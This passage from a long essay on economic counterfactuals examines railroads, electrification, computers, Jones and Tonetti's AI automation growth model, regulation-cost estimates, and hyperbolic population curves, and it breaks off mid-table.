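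Leunig calls this a very strong claim, since David named no industry it applied to, but gives a good example himself. By 1897 the mail-order company Sears had a 786-page catalogue, and it could never have served customers across the country by canal boat. The manufacturing data support the claim less. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that better market access increased the number of factories in a county but hardly changed their average size. Costs could still have fallen because firms were near one another, or because national companies grew up after 1880, when the study's detailed data end.

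In *Logic and Society* (1978), the philosopher Jon Elster objected to the imagined world itself. Fogel had suggested that without railroads, inventors might have developed motor vehicles sooner. This is plausible, because anyone who could carry goods by road at half the cost of using a wagon would have made a fortune. If it is true, railroads mattered even less than Fogel's canals imply.

But to predict earlier motor vehicles, one needs a theory of invention, presumably that inventors respond to strong demand for transport when the necessary parts are available. The same theory would predict railroads, because the demand already existed in the 1820s, as did iron rails and steam engines, which had been pumping out mines for a century. The assumption that nobody built railroads therefore contradicts the theory used to work out its consequences. This is the problem of cotenability again, and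 it gets worse as the theory improves. A weaker theory would avoid the contradiction but couldn't predict the motor vehicle.

Fogel's defenders can reply that his main calculation needs no theory of invention. It takes the economy of 1890 as given and estimates what it would have cost to move the same goods without railroads.

That defence works, but it leaves part of the original question unanswered. Rostow had claimed that railroads started a process of growth, and the accounts of a single year can't show how the economy would have grown over the previous fifty years without them.

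A smaller change to history avoids much of Elster's difficulty. If railroad construction had simply stopped at some date, perhaps because investors lost money and confidence, nobody would have to explain why the whole technology failed to appear. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that productivity in 1890 would have been 9.9 percent lower with only the railroads of 1870, and 15.6 percent lower with only those of 1860. These estimates still depend on the same assumptions about distortions and migration.

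### Canals that others can test

Fogel's imagined country has a great advantage over the Dark Ages graph, which shows only a slope, because he specified it in enough detail for other people to test its parts. Hornbeck and Rotemberg put his 5,000 miles of canals into their own model and found that the loss fell only from 26.7 to 23.5 percent, so the canals would have made up for just 12 percent of the damage. Donaldson and Hornbeck's 2013 paper had found almost the same share, 13 percent, using land values. Fogel therefore seems to have been too optimistic about canals, and his critics could show this because he had said where the canals would go.

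Even when the alternative is specified, estimates for the same country in the same year run from under 1 percent of GNP for the long-distance food trade to 27 percent for the whole economy. They differ partly because they cover different amounts of the economy. Much of the remaining difference comes from two assumptions that we can't check by mapping canals: how many people would have come to America without railroads, and how much more an extra dollar of inputs would have produced than it cost.

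## Electric motors, computers and the slow arrival of productivity

Fogel had to imagine an America without railroads, but American factory owners actually removed an old obstacle, the central steam engine, when they switched to electric power. The records show what limited them next. They could buy electricity from 1882, but manufacturing productivity took off only in the 1920s.

Paul David, the economic historian who had criticised Fogel's method in 1969, made this delay famous with a short 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*.

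### From shafts to motors

In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion from these shafts to shorter ones and from those to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory. Belts ran between floors through holes in the ceiling, which also let fires spread.

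The first owners to install large motors put them where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The motor let the mill use water power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

In the 1890s some companies began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off a department that had no work, and they typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel made up at most about 3 percent of the cost of a product, so this cut that cost by less than 1 percent.

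The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and run overhead cranes where the shafts had been. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Manufacturers with good results were probably keener to report them, so the typical gain may have been smaller. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

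Separate motors were expensive because each had to be powerful enough for its machine's heaviest work, so their total capacity was often five to seven times that of a single motor driving the same group of machines. David also emphasised that an old steam-powered factory was worth running for as long as it worked, so many owners had no reason to build a new one. Some engineers still defended group drive in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its long shafts until 1962.

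The table combines Devine's figures with horsepower counts from Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*. The last two columns set 1879 at 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 4.5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | About half | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

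Between 1919 and 1929, factories increased output by 64 percent with 5 percent less labour and only 8 percent more capital. Economists measure such gains as growth in total factor productivity (TFP), output relative to labour and capital combined. David and Wright found in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s.

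Electric motors alone weren't enough to speed up productivity growth, because their share of factory power rose from a twentieth to about half before growth accelerated. The timing fits the slow rebuilding of factories, but we can't tell from it how much of the boom came from electricity. Assembly lines spread in the same years, and immigration had fallen sharply since 1914, which gave employers another reason to save labour. Someone who predicted in 1890 that electricity would transform manufacturing would have been right, but a graph showing the gain starting that year would have been about thirty years too early.

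### Computers and the productivity statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown by about 3.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1972. It grew by 1.3 percent a year from 1972 to 1988 and by 0.8 percent from 1988 to 1996, according to figures in David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*.

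Some economists thought the statistics were missing real improvements, while others thought computers were too small a part of the economy to matter much. Daniel Sichel estimated that hardware earned 0.9 percent of national income and software 0.7 percent, while the amounts in use grew by about 17 and 15 percent a year. Multiplying each share by the matching growth rate and adding the results gives a contribution to economic growth of only 0.26 percentage points a year. David accepted that this might be right but said it didn't explain why TFP growth had collapsed. He thought that, as with electricity, companies needed decades to develop the skills, buildings and forms of organisation that would make the new technology productive.

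He expected productivity growth to revive strongly but warned that this was not guaranteed. Growth picked up in the late 1990s but slowed again in the mid-2000s, so electricity is an imperfect guide to computers.

Charles Jones gives a more striking version of Solow's puzzle in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Desktop computers now have about 100 million times as many transistors as those available in the 1970s, but American growth has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. If that increase took fifty years, the number of transistors doubled about every two years, while average income doubles every 35. Jones's explanation is that people must still do part of the work, such as deciding which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

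The comparison doesn't show that computers contributed little, because growth might have slowed without them. In slides for a talk of the same name, Jones (2026) suggests that electricity, engines and semiconductors may have kept growth at 2 percent. Growth can stay steady because a new invention is useless, or because very useful inventions keep arriving just as the gains from earlier ones run out.

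### The arithmetic of weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this idea into a model. The economy's output depends on many tasks, all of them essential:

*Y* = [sum over all tasks *i* of *α*ᵢ × *Y*ᵢ^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

*Y* is total output, *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* done, and *α*ᵢ is that task's weight. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one task can replace another. If *σ* is below one, no amount of one task makes up for the lack of another, so the tasks are weak links.

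The formula becomes much simpler with two tasks of equal weight and an elasticity of one half. Both exponents are then −1, and

*Y* = 2 / (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂)

Suppose each task starts at 1, so that output is also 1, and only the first task improves:

| Amount of task 1 | Amount of task 2 | Output | Share of income earned by task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 9% |
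| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.00 | 0% |

Output can at most double, for the same reason that the ten-step job could not take less than a day. The last column shows that when the elasticity is below one, a task's share of income falls as the task becomes abundant. Something like this has happened to computers. Their share of business income rose to about 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although companies now use far more computing power.

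The same formula shows what happens if AI does some set of tasks in unlimited amounts. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of GDP, then

new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. With an elasticity of one half, the exponent is 1, and unlimited software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. The table shows how this gain changes with the elasticity. It also includes a case in which AI takes over all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP.

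| Tasks done without limit | Gain in GDP if *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (33% of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

For cognitive work, the result depends almost entirely on the elasticity *σ*. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They note that studies of how easily capital replaces labour almost always find values below one. One literature review settles on 0.3, and another recent study on 0.5 to 0.7. Those values are upper limits for *σ*, because companies can also replace labour by automating more tasks. Conversable Economist (2026) reports a newer calculation from the summer 2026 version of Jones's essay, in which cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and GDP still rises by only 19 percent. This implies an elasticity of about 0.2.

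These gains are probably too low, even if the elasticity is right. The formula keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, as if everyone whose work AI took over stopped working. If they instead moved to the remaining two thirds of the economy and were just as productive there, output of those tasks would rise by half, and the gain would be nearly 80 percent instead of 19. Many of them would need training and equipment first, so the true figure should be in between.

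### Freezing automation in 1950

In the full model, either machines or people can do each task:

*Y*ᵢ = *ψ*ₖᵢ*K*ᵢ + *ψ*ₗᵢ*L*ᵢ

*K*ᵢ and *L*ᵢ are the capital and labour used on task *i*, and the two *ψ* terms are what one unit of each can produce. A company automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a person. At that moment the two cost the same, so switching brings no immediate gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving quickly and people hardly improve. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American business since 1950, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs.

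They then ask what would have happened if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. TFP actually grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, more than doubling. Without new automation, better machines help less and less, so 87 percent of that growth disappears and productivity rises by about 12 percent over the whole period.

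| Sector | Automation frozen in | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|
| All private business | 1950 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 57% |
| Retail | 1987 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 50% |
| Computers | 1987 | 20% |

The 87 percent isn't automation's share of growth, because in the same model growth would also have vanished if machines had improved as slowly as people. The two losses add up to well over 100 percent, like the losses from removing seed and irrigation. Jones and Tonetti also acknowledge a problem of cotenability, since engineers would hardly have improved machines at the same rate for seventy years if nobody could use them for anything new.

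The weakest part is the count of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list at least a hundred essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far companies had automated each one in each decade. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation had advanced half as fast as estimated, the gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method could no longer show that freezing automation mattered much. With the original count but an elasticity of 0.1, the loss is 57 percent.

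The results have also changed between versions. In February 2026, a summary by Markus' Academy (2026) attributed around half of past growth to automation. The abstract that Marginal Revolution (2026) quoted that month put the gap at 5 points or more, using a slightly different definition. The draft of 29 March gives a gap of at least 3 points, with a warning that the numbers may change again.

### An explosion that takes decades

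Jones and Tonetti simulate future growth as a feedback loop. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines, and the machines then take over more tasks in both production and research. In one simulation machines improve at the rate they have across American business, and in the other at the rate they have in the computer industry. The figures below come from slides Jones presented in May 2026, which are newer than the March draft.

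If past trends continue, growth rises from 2 percent a year to 3 percent over about sixty years, and average income in 2060 is 15 percent higher than it would have been at a constant 2 percent. If every industry improves like computers, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, when income is about three times the old trend, and then explodes. In the March draft, where growth was a little slower, income became infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks could never be automated.

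Even if people must always do only 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 percent a year. But in the slower simulation, for about 75 years this future looks the same as one with full automation. So even with decades of accurate growth figures, we might not be able to tell which of the two we were in.

The faster simulation is a poor guide to when an explosion would happen, because it begins in 2020 with growth already above 4 percent, about twice the actual American rate since then. It is more useful as an estimate of how long an explosion would take once machines everywhere started improving as fast as they do in the simulation.

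The slower simulation is also close to a tipping point. In the March draft, growth explodes if a measure of how strongly it feeds on itself exceeds 1. The estimate is 0.95 for American business and 2.06 for the computer industry. At 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, although that would take a very long time. At 0.90, it would settle at 9 percent. The data aren't good enough to distinguish 0.95 from 1.

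### Which assumptions make it slow

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the model is a reasonable way to account for past growth but unlikely to change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy soon. He was replying to an earlier draft, but his main objections apply to the later one too. In the model, every new idea improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct research at whichever tasks were holding them back. The model also has no separate stock of AI ideas, so AI can't improve itself faster than the rest of technology. And its parameters come from decades of data in which the last few years of AI progress hardly count.

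The point about directing research is a good one, but electricity only partly supports it. Factory owners knew what was wrong with shafts and had good reason to replace them, but their old buildings slowed them down. AI that does office work should need less rebuilding than an electric factory did, though companies will still have to reorganise their work around it.

Coey also proposes adding "digital workers", whose number would grow with investment in AI. Adding them would change the model less than it seems to, because its machines can already do a whole task without people. They would speed up growth a great deal only if they could do the tasks that machines can't do yet, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon they will be able to.

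The blogger Bayesian Investor makes this explicit in a July 2026 post. He accepts that the slow growth comes mostly from the low elasticity, which is 0.2 in the version he discusses, but argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the scarce tasks no longer need human labour. He expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones's examples of work that people will probably still do for several decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor thinks that by about 2030 AI will be better than people at any such task that growth depends on.

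He is right that the model can't rule this out, since its pace of automation comes from history. His evidence is good for cognitive tasks, where AI systems can complete longer and longer pieces of work. For physical tasks, he mostly assumes that the same pattern will hold, and says the remaining problems are ordinary hardware engineering. Even if robots become as capable as he expects, someone has to build enough of them. He expects other limits, such as energy, to become the main constraint once labour is no longer scarce.

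### AI's effect so far

Forecasts made in 2024 for the following decade differed widely. According to Jones and Tonetti, the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected 0.7. After ten years, productivity would be less than 1 percent higher under Acemoglu's forecast and about 7 percent higher under Aghion and Bunel's. Even the larger effect would be hard to identify early on. Growth in output per hour fell by half a percentage point between 1972–88 and 1988–96, and in 2000 economists were still arguing about why. Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 at the latest, too early to test either forecast.

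Single occupations give an earlier indication of AI's effects. Jones mentions that Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from late 2025, does better than any human on a two-hour coding exam set by its developer, Anthropic. But the exam tests one task, and most jobs combine several. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, so software that speeds up the reading can make the rest of their work more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI can take over their whole job.

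## Modern graphs that blame regulation for lost growth

Computers revived American productivity growth only for a while, and some writers think government was the real obstacle. The economists John Dawson and John Seater have estimated what federal rules cost the whole economy. Peter Lang has done the same for nuclear power, and the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall for energy in general.

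### Counting pages of rules

In 2013 Dawson and Seater estimated that the federal regulation added since 1949 had cut American growth by about two percentage points a year. They calculated that without it, GDP in 2011 would have been $53.9 trillion instead of $15.1 trillion. Reason's *Federal Regulations Have Made You 75 Percent Poorer* put the loss at $277,000 a year for the average household.

Dawson and Seater measured regulation by the number of pages in the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains every federal rule in force. The Code grew from 19,335 pages in 1949 to 134,261 in 2005. In an early draft, *Federal Regulation and Aggregate Economic Growth* (2008), they argue that complicated rules usually take more pages and that narrower measures can mislead. For example, an index covering seven industries, including gas and railways, fell by 66 percent between 1978 and 1998, while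 the Code grew by 47 percent.

Those figures also show that rules can multiply while markets become freer. Statistics Canada's *Regulatory Accumulation, Business Dynamism and Economic Growth in Canada* (2025) gives the example of airlines, which have to follow more and more rules on safety and customer relations, even though new domestic carriers can now enter a market the government once protected. Counting pages of regulation doesn't distinguish rules that open a market from rules that close it.

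In simplified form, Dawson and Seater's equation is

log of output in year *t* = *α* + (*β* + *γR* + *δR*²) × *t* + *ω* × log *R* + other terms

*R* is the number of pages, and the Greek letters are constants fitted to the record from 1949 to 2005. The other terms include taxes. The part in brackets is the growth trend, so extra pages can slow growth permanently instead of causing a one-time loss. To find the cost of regulation, they recalculated output with *R* held at its 1949 level.

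Over 62 years, small differences in a growth rate produce large differences in output. Two points a year multiply output by 1.02⁶², or about 3.4. An error of a tenth of a point would change the 2011 figure by about $3 trillion, and the published estimates differ by much more than a tenth of a point. The 2008 draft used the same page counts for the same years and put the loss at one point a year. Dawson's own later estimate, in *Regulation and Productivity Growth* (2020), is 1.4 points for 1949–2016. Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto found 0.8 points, using a different measure and a period that starts in 1977. The table applies each rate to the same 62 years.

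| Estimate | Growth lost per year | Output without the added rules, relative to actual | Implied GDP in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawson and Seater, 2013 | 2.0 points | 3.4 times | $52 trillion |
| Dawson, later estimate | 1.4 points | 2.4 times | $36 trillion |
| Dawson and Seater, 2008 draft | 1.0 points | 1.9 times | $28 trillion |
| Coffey and colleagues | 0.8 points | 1.6 times | $25 trillion |

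The estimates move so much partly because the method fits many constants to few years of data. The 2013 search allowed up to 46 constants, and the final equation for productivity had 23, with only 57 years of data. When Dawson added eleven years, the best equation needed only 15 constants, and the estimated average loss of productivity growth fell from 1.95 percentage points a year to about 1. The new estimate also shows regulation doing increasing harm during the productivity slowdown of the 1970s, whereas the original showed the opposite. Dawson is right that more data and fewer constants make the new estimate more trustworthy, but this also means that the famous original was not very trustworthy.

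It is also hard to show that the rules caused the slower growth. Dawson and Seater found that changes in the page count helped predict later changes in output, but not the other way round. This makes it less likely that slow growth produced the rules, but something else could still have caused both. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, warn that such evidence from a single country shows causation "only with strong assumptions". They compared industries instead, and found that the rate of new business openings had fallen in lightly regulated industries as well as heavily regulated ones. Their study covers only start-ups and job turnover, so it doesn't rule out regulation affecting growth in other ways.

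The smaller estimate by Coffey and colleagues also has problems. In Econbrowser's *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth* (2017), the economist Menzie Chinn points out that actual GDP first falls clearly below their no-regulation line in 2008, 28 years after the simulation begins. There was a severe recession that year, and he suspects that the model failed to account for it. He also cites research in which the quality of regulation matters for growth, perhaps more than its quantity.

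The nineteenth century offers a rough test, because there was very little federal regulation then. Reason notes that the economy grew by 4.5 percent a year between 1870 and 1900, and calculates that the same rate from 1949 would have roughly doubled today's GDP. But the population grew by about 2.3 percent a year in that earlier period and by only 1.2 percent between 1949 and 2011. Output per person therefore grew by about 2.2 percent a year in the lightly regulated period and 2.0 percent in the heavily regulated one. Dawson and Seater's line requires 4 percent. South Korea and a few other countries have grown that fast for decades while catching up with richer ones, but no country that was already among the richest has done so for sixty years. (A defender could say that science gave the twentieth century more to work with.)

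Other rich countries grew at similar rates to the United States after 1949, so either they all added equally harmful rules or something else limited growth. When Reason asked the two economists about this by email, Dawson replied that we can't infer what regulation did in each country from similar growth rates, and that many studies find large negative effects in Europe. Seater said every study he had seen found that regulation strongly reduced growth. They may well be right that regulation slows growth, but that doesn't support a figure of two percentage points a year.

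The imagined economy is also hard to make consistent. The Cato Institute notes that real GDP and the Code both grew about sevenfold between 1949 and 2005, and that people often defend regulation by arguing that a growing economy needs more of it. Some rules exist only because of new products. An economy 3.4 times as large as the real one would presumably have even more jet aircraft, drugs and chemicals, but only the rules of 1949 to manage them. GDP also leaves out much of what regulation is for, such as cleaner air, so even a correct estimate of lost output wouldn't show whether the rules were worth having.

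### Nuclear power at a tenth of the cost

A single industry should be easier to judge. *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (Lang, 2017) uses reactor construction costs from seven countries, which had built 58 percent of the world's power reactors, to calculate a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total world capacity doubles. In the United States the rate was 23 percent until 1967 and −94 percent afterwards, meaning that cost then nearly doubled with each doubling of world capacity. Costs in other countries began to rise a few years later.

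He calculates that if the early learning rates had continued, a reactor in 2015 would have cost 5 to 15 percent of its actual price in every country except India. An American reactor would have cost $349 per kilowatt of capacity, before interest, instead of roughly $4,000. Faster construction would have lowered the range to 2 to 10 percent. If the world had kept adding 30 gigawatts a year from 1985, and the electricity had replaced coal, about 4.2 million fewer people would have died from air pollution and accidents. If construction had instead kept accelerating as it did between 1960 and 1976, 9.5 million fewer would have died.

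Most of the cost gap comes from the recorded increase in costs after 1967 rather than from the savings projected by extending the early trend. World capacity doubled about four times between 1967 and 2015, and four reductions of 23 percent leave a little over a third of the starting cost. Lang's American line must therefore have stood at about $1,000 in 1967. If costs had stayed at that level, reactors would still cost only a quarter of what they do.

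The early costs are an unreliable starting point, though. Reactors grew at least tenfold from small demonstration plants during these years, which lowers the cost per kilowatt, but that growth can't continue forever. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse also sold several plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, so customers paid less than the plants cost to build.

South Korea is Lang's best evidence that costs could have kept falling. It started building reactors in 1972, after the first steep cost increases elsewhere, and has had a learning rate of 33 percent since. This is strong evidence against the idea that reactors must always become more expensive. But a Korean reactor cost around $2,000 per kilowatt in 2015, nearly six times what Lang projects for an American one.

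Lang defends his projections by arguing that no physical or technical reason prevented the early rates from continuing, and that air travel had a learning rate of 27 percent while becoming far safer. This comparison supports his argument about costs but weakens the case against regulation, because few industries have stricter safety rules than airlines. He leaves the causes of the increase to others, but names public fear of nuclear power, and the political and regulatory response to it, as a likely root cause.

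Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that indirect costs, such as engineering services and on-site supervision, made up 72 percent of the increase in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987. More than half of the increase came from "soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled over about four decades, partly because of safety rules but mainly because workers got less done per hour. Later plants of a given design also cost more than the first one, the opposite of what a learning curve would predict.

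These findings make it hard to blame everything on safety equipment, but regulation could also have raised costs in other ways. If inspectors change a requirement halfway through construction, engineers have to redraw plans and workers wait or redo finished work. The accounts then show more engineering and lower productivity, much as they would if the project were poorly managed. Extra work also costs more when work is slow, so there may be no single correct share of the cost to assign to regulation.

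Prices for materials and labour rose for everyone, but the cost of building American coal plants increased by less than a factor of two between 1968 and 2006. The cost of American reactors increased by a factor of about seven between those started in 1968 and those started in 1978. Something specific to nuclear power clearly went wrong, and regulation is very likely an important part of the reason.

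The estimate of deaths avoided is less secure than the claim about costs. It comes from multiplying the extra nuclear electricity by 60 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power, which assumes that reactors would have replaced coal wherever people burned it. Most of the growth in coal power after 1985 was in China, which was only then starting to build its first commercial reactor. Cheaper Western designs might have helped, but China would still have needed to train engineers and build factories.

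### Energy and flying cars

Hall makes the broadest claim, in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). He says that the energy available to civilisation grew by about 7 percent a year from the first steam pumps, around 1700, until the 1970s. He attributes three percentage points of this to population, two to efficiency and two to greater use per person. He calls this trend the Henry Adams curve, after an American historian who made his own forecast from the growth of coal power. American energy use per person stopped rising in the 1970s, which Hall blames on regulation, lawsuits and what he calls "ergophobia", a belief that using energy is wrong in itself. He also compares old science-fiction predictions with what happened, and finds that the technologies that never arrived were mostly those that needed a lot of energy.

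Americans now use about a fifth less energy per person than in 1973. If use per person had kept growing by 2 percent a year for fifty years, it would be about 3.4 times what it is. But that trend depends on what counts as energy. Americans burned enormous amounts of firewood in 1850, and when that is included, US Energy Information Administration figures show that use per person grew by only 1 percent a year between then and 1973. Growth of 2 percent is typical of the years after 1950. If the slower trend had continued, use per person would be about 2.1 times what it is.

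Oil prices are an obvious rival explanation for the break. They roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74 and more than doubled again by 1980, because of decisions and wars in the Middle East. American regulation partly offset the increase, since price controls kept domestic oil cheaper than imports until 1981. People responded to higher prices by buying smaller cars and insulating buildings, and the United States now uses less than half as much energy per dollar of GDP as in 1973.

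Hall reasonably answers the point about efficiency by noting that engines had been getting more efficient for centuries, and people had used the savings to do more. Oil prices cannot be the whole explanation either, because they collapsed in 1986 and stayed fairly low until about 2000, yet energy use per person recovered by only about a tenth. By then many households already had the heating and cars they wanted, and heavy industry was moving abroad.

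France is a good test of how much hostility to nuclear power mattered, because it built reactors quickly and got 75 percent of its electricity from them by 1989. Its energy use per person still grew much more slowly than 2 percent a year. Iceland has abundant cheap power and uses more than twice as much energy per person as the United States, but Icelanders are about as rich as Americans. About two thirds of Iceland's electricity goes to aluminium smelters. However, a country of fewer than half a million people could hardly have invented flying cars by itself.

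Fogel's method for railroads gives a rough estimate of what cheap nuclear power would have been worth. Americans spent about 2 percent of GDP on electricity in 2015, so even if generation and delivery had been free, they would have saved only that 2 percent on the electricity they already used. Hall could fairly object that this leaves out everything people might have invented to use cheap power, which is his main argument. But the size of the loss then depends on machines nobody has built.

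His evidence is better on small aircraft. American manufacturers delivered almost 18,000 planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, while the cost of lawsuits over old planes rose sharply. In 1994 Congress barred most such suits once a plane was eighteen years old. Deliveries had tripled by 2000, so the lawsuits had probably done real damage, but deliveries were still only about a sixth of their 1978 level.

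## The world growth curve that pointed to infinity

Henry Adams, the historian after whom Hall named his energy curve, made a bolder forecast than Hall. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of the autobiography he printed privately in 1907, Adams wrote that the useful power people got from coal had doubled every ten years since 1840. He took the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 steamer, halved it for each decade back to 1835, and got 234 horsepower, which he considered accurate enough.

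He then applied the same rate to heat, chemistry and knowledge. He suggested a doubling every 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, since "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He chose a law of squares for thought, and remarked that any other formula would do as well. Unlike the maker of the Dark Ages graph, he thought the medieval break in progress was "only apparent", because Europeans had acquired gunpowder, the compass, clocks and paper. He concluded that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. At his rate, power would have grown about a thousandfold in the twentieth century, whereas the world's energy use grew roughly tenfold.

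According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Adams expected in a later essay, from 1909, that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He assumed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electric phase would last 17 years and the next one four, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. Giving the mechanical phase another hundred years moves the end to about 2025. The result also depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so counting in months would make the electric phase five years long instead of 17.

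### Doomsday on a Friday

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that crowding usually slows the growth of animal populations, because animals compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might instead get better at keeping its members alive. Their best fit was

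population in year *t* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

This is hyperbolic growth, and the population becomes infinite when the bottom of the fraction reaches zero, on about 13 November 2026. The typical error was 7 percent, and the date was uncertain by five and a half years either way. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* described the equations as "earnest and scholarly", although the choice of a Friday the thirteenth suggests that the three were at least partly joking.

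The table compares the formula with the figures Kremer (1993) used in *Population Growth and Technological Change* up to 1990, and with United Nations estimates after that.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
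| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

In 2026 the world has about 8.3 billion people. In *1960*, a 2019 essay on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander names 1960 as the last year in which the equations held. But Umpleby's 1987 paper, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, found that the population was still ahead of the formula's prediction, and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found the same for 1994. The growth rate fell below the formula's before the population did. In the 1980s the population grew by 1.8 percent a year, while the formula required about 2.4 percent. For some twenty years, the formula gave roughly the right population even though its growth rate was too high.

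### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism that would produce such a curve:

1. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions.
2. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, and everyone can use it. Technology therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population.
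3. Better technology lets the same land feed more people. As Thomas Malthus had argued, the population then grows until income per person falls back to its old level.
4. The larger population invents faster, and the cycle speeds up.

If *A* is the level of technology, *p* the population and land is fixed, output is *A* × *p*^*α* and income per person is *A* × *p*^(*α*−1). Because income always returns to the same level,

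growth rate of *p* = (growth rate of *A*) / (1 − *α*) = *g* × *p* / (1 − *α*)

Here *g* is research productivity per person, and 1 − *α* is land's share of output. If that share is a third, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people. The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives almost exactly von Foerster's curve.

Kremer tested this on population estimates that go back a million years. Growth averaged less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 percent from then until 1600. Across the whole series, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

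Belgians can use inventions from anywhere, so they benefit from the number of inventors in the world, and the theory doesn't imply that large countries should be richer than small ones. A proper comparison needs places that couldn't share ideas. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age created some around 10,000 BC by covering the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Almost no technology passed between them until about 1500. Kremer set the model to match the Old World's population density in 1500 and calculated what it implied for the other regions.

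| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in about 1500 | Model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | Set to match |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
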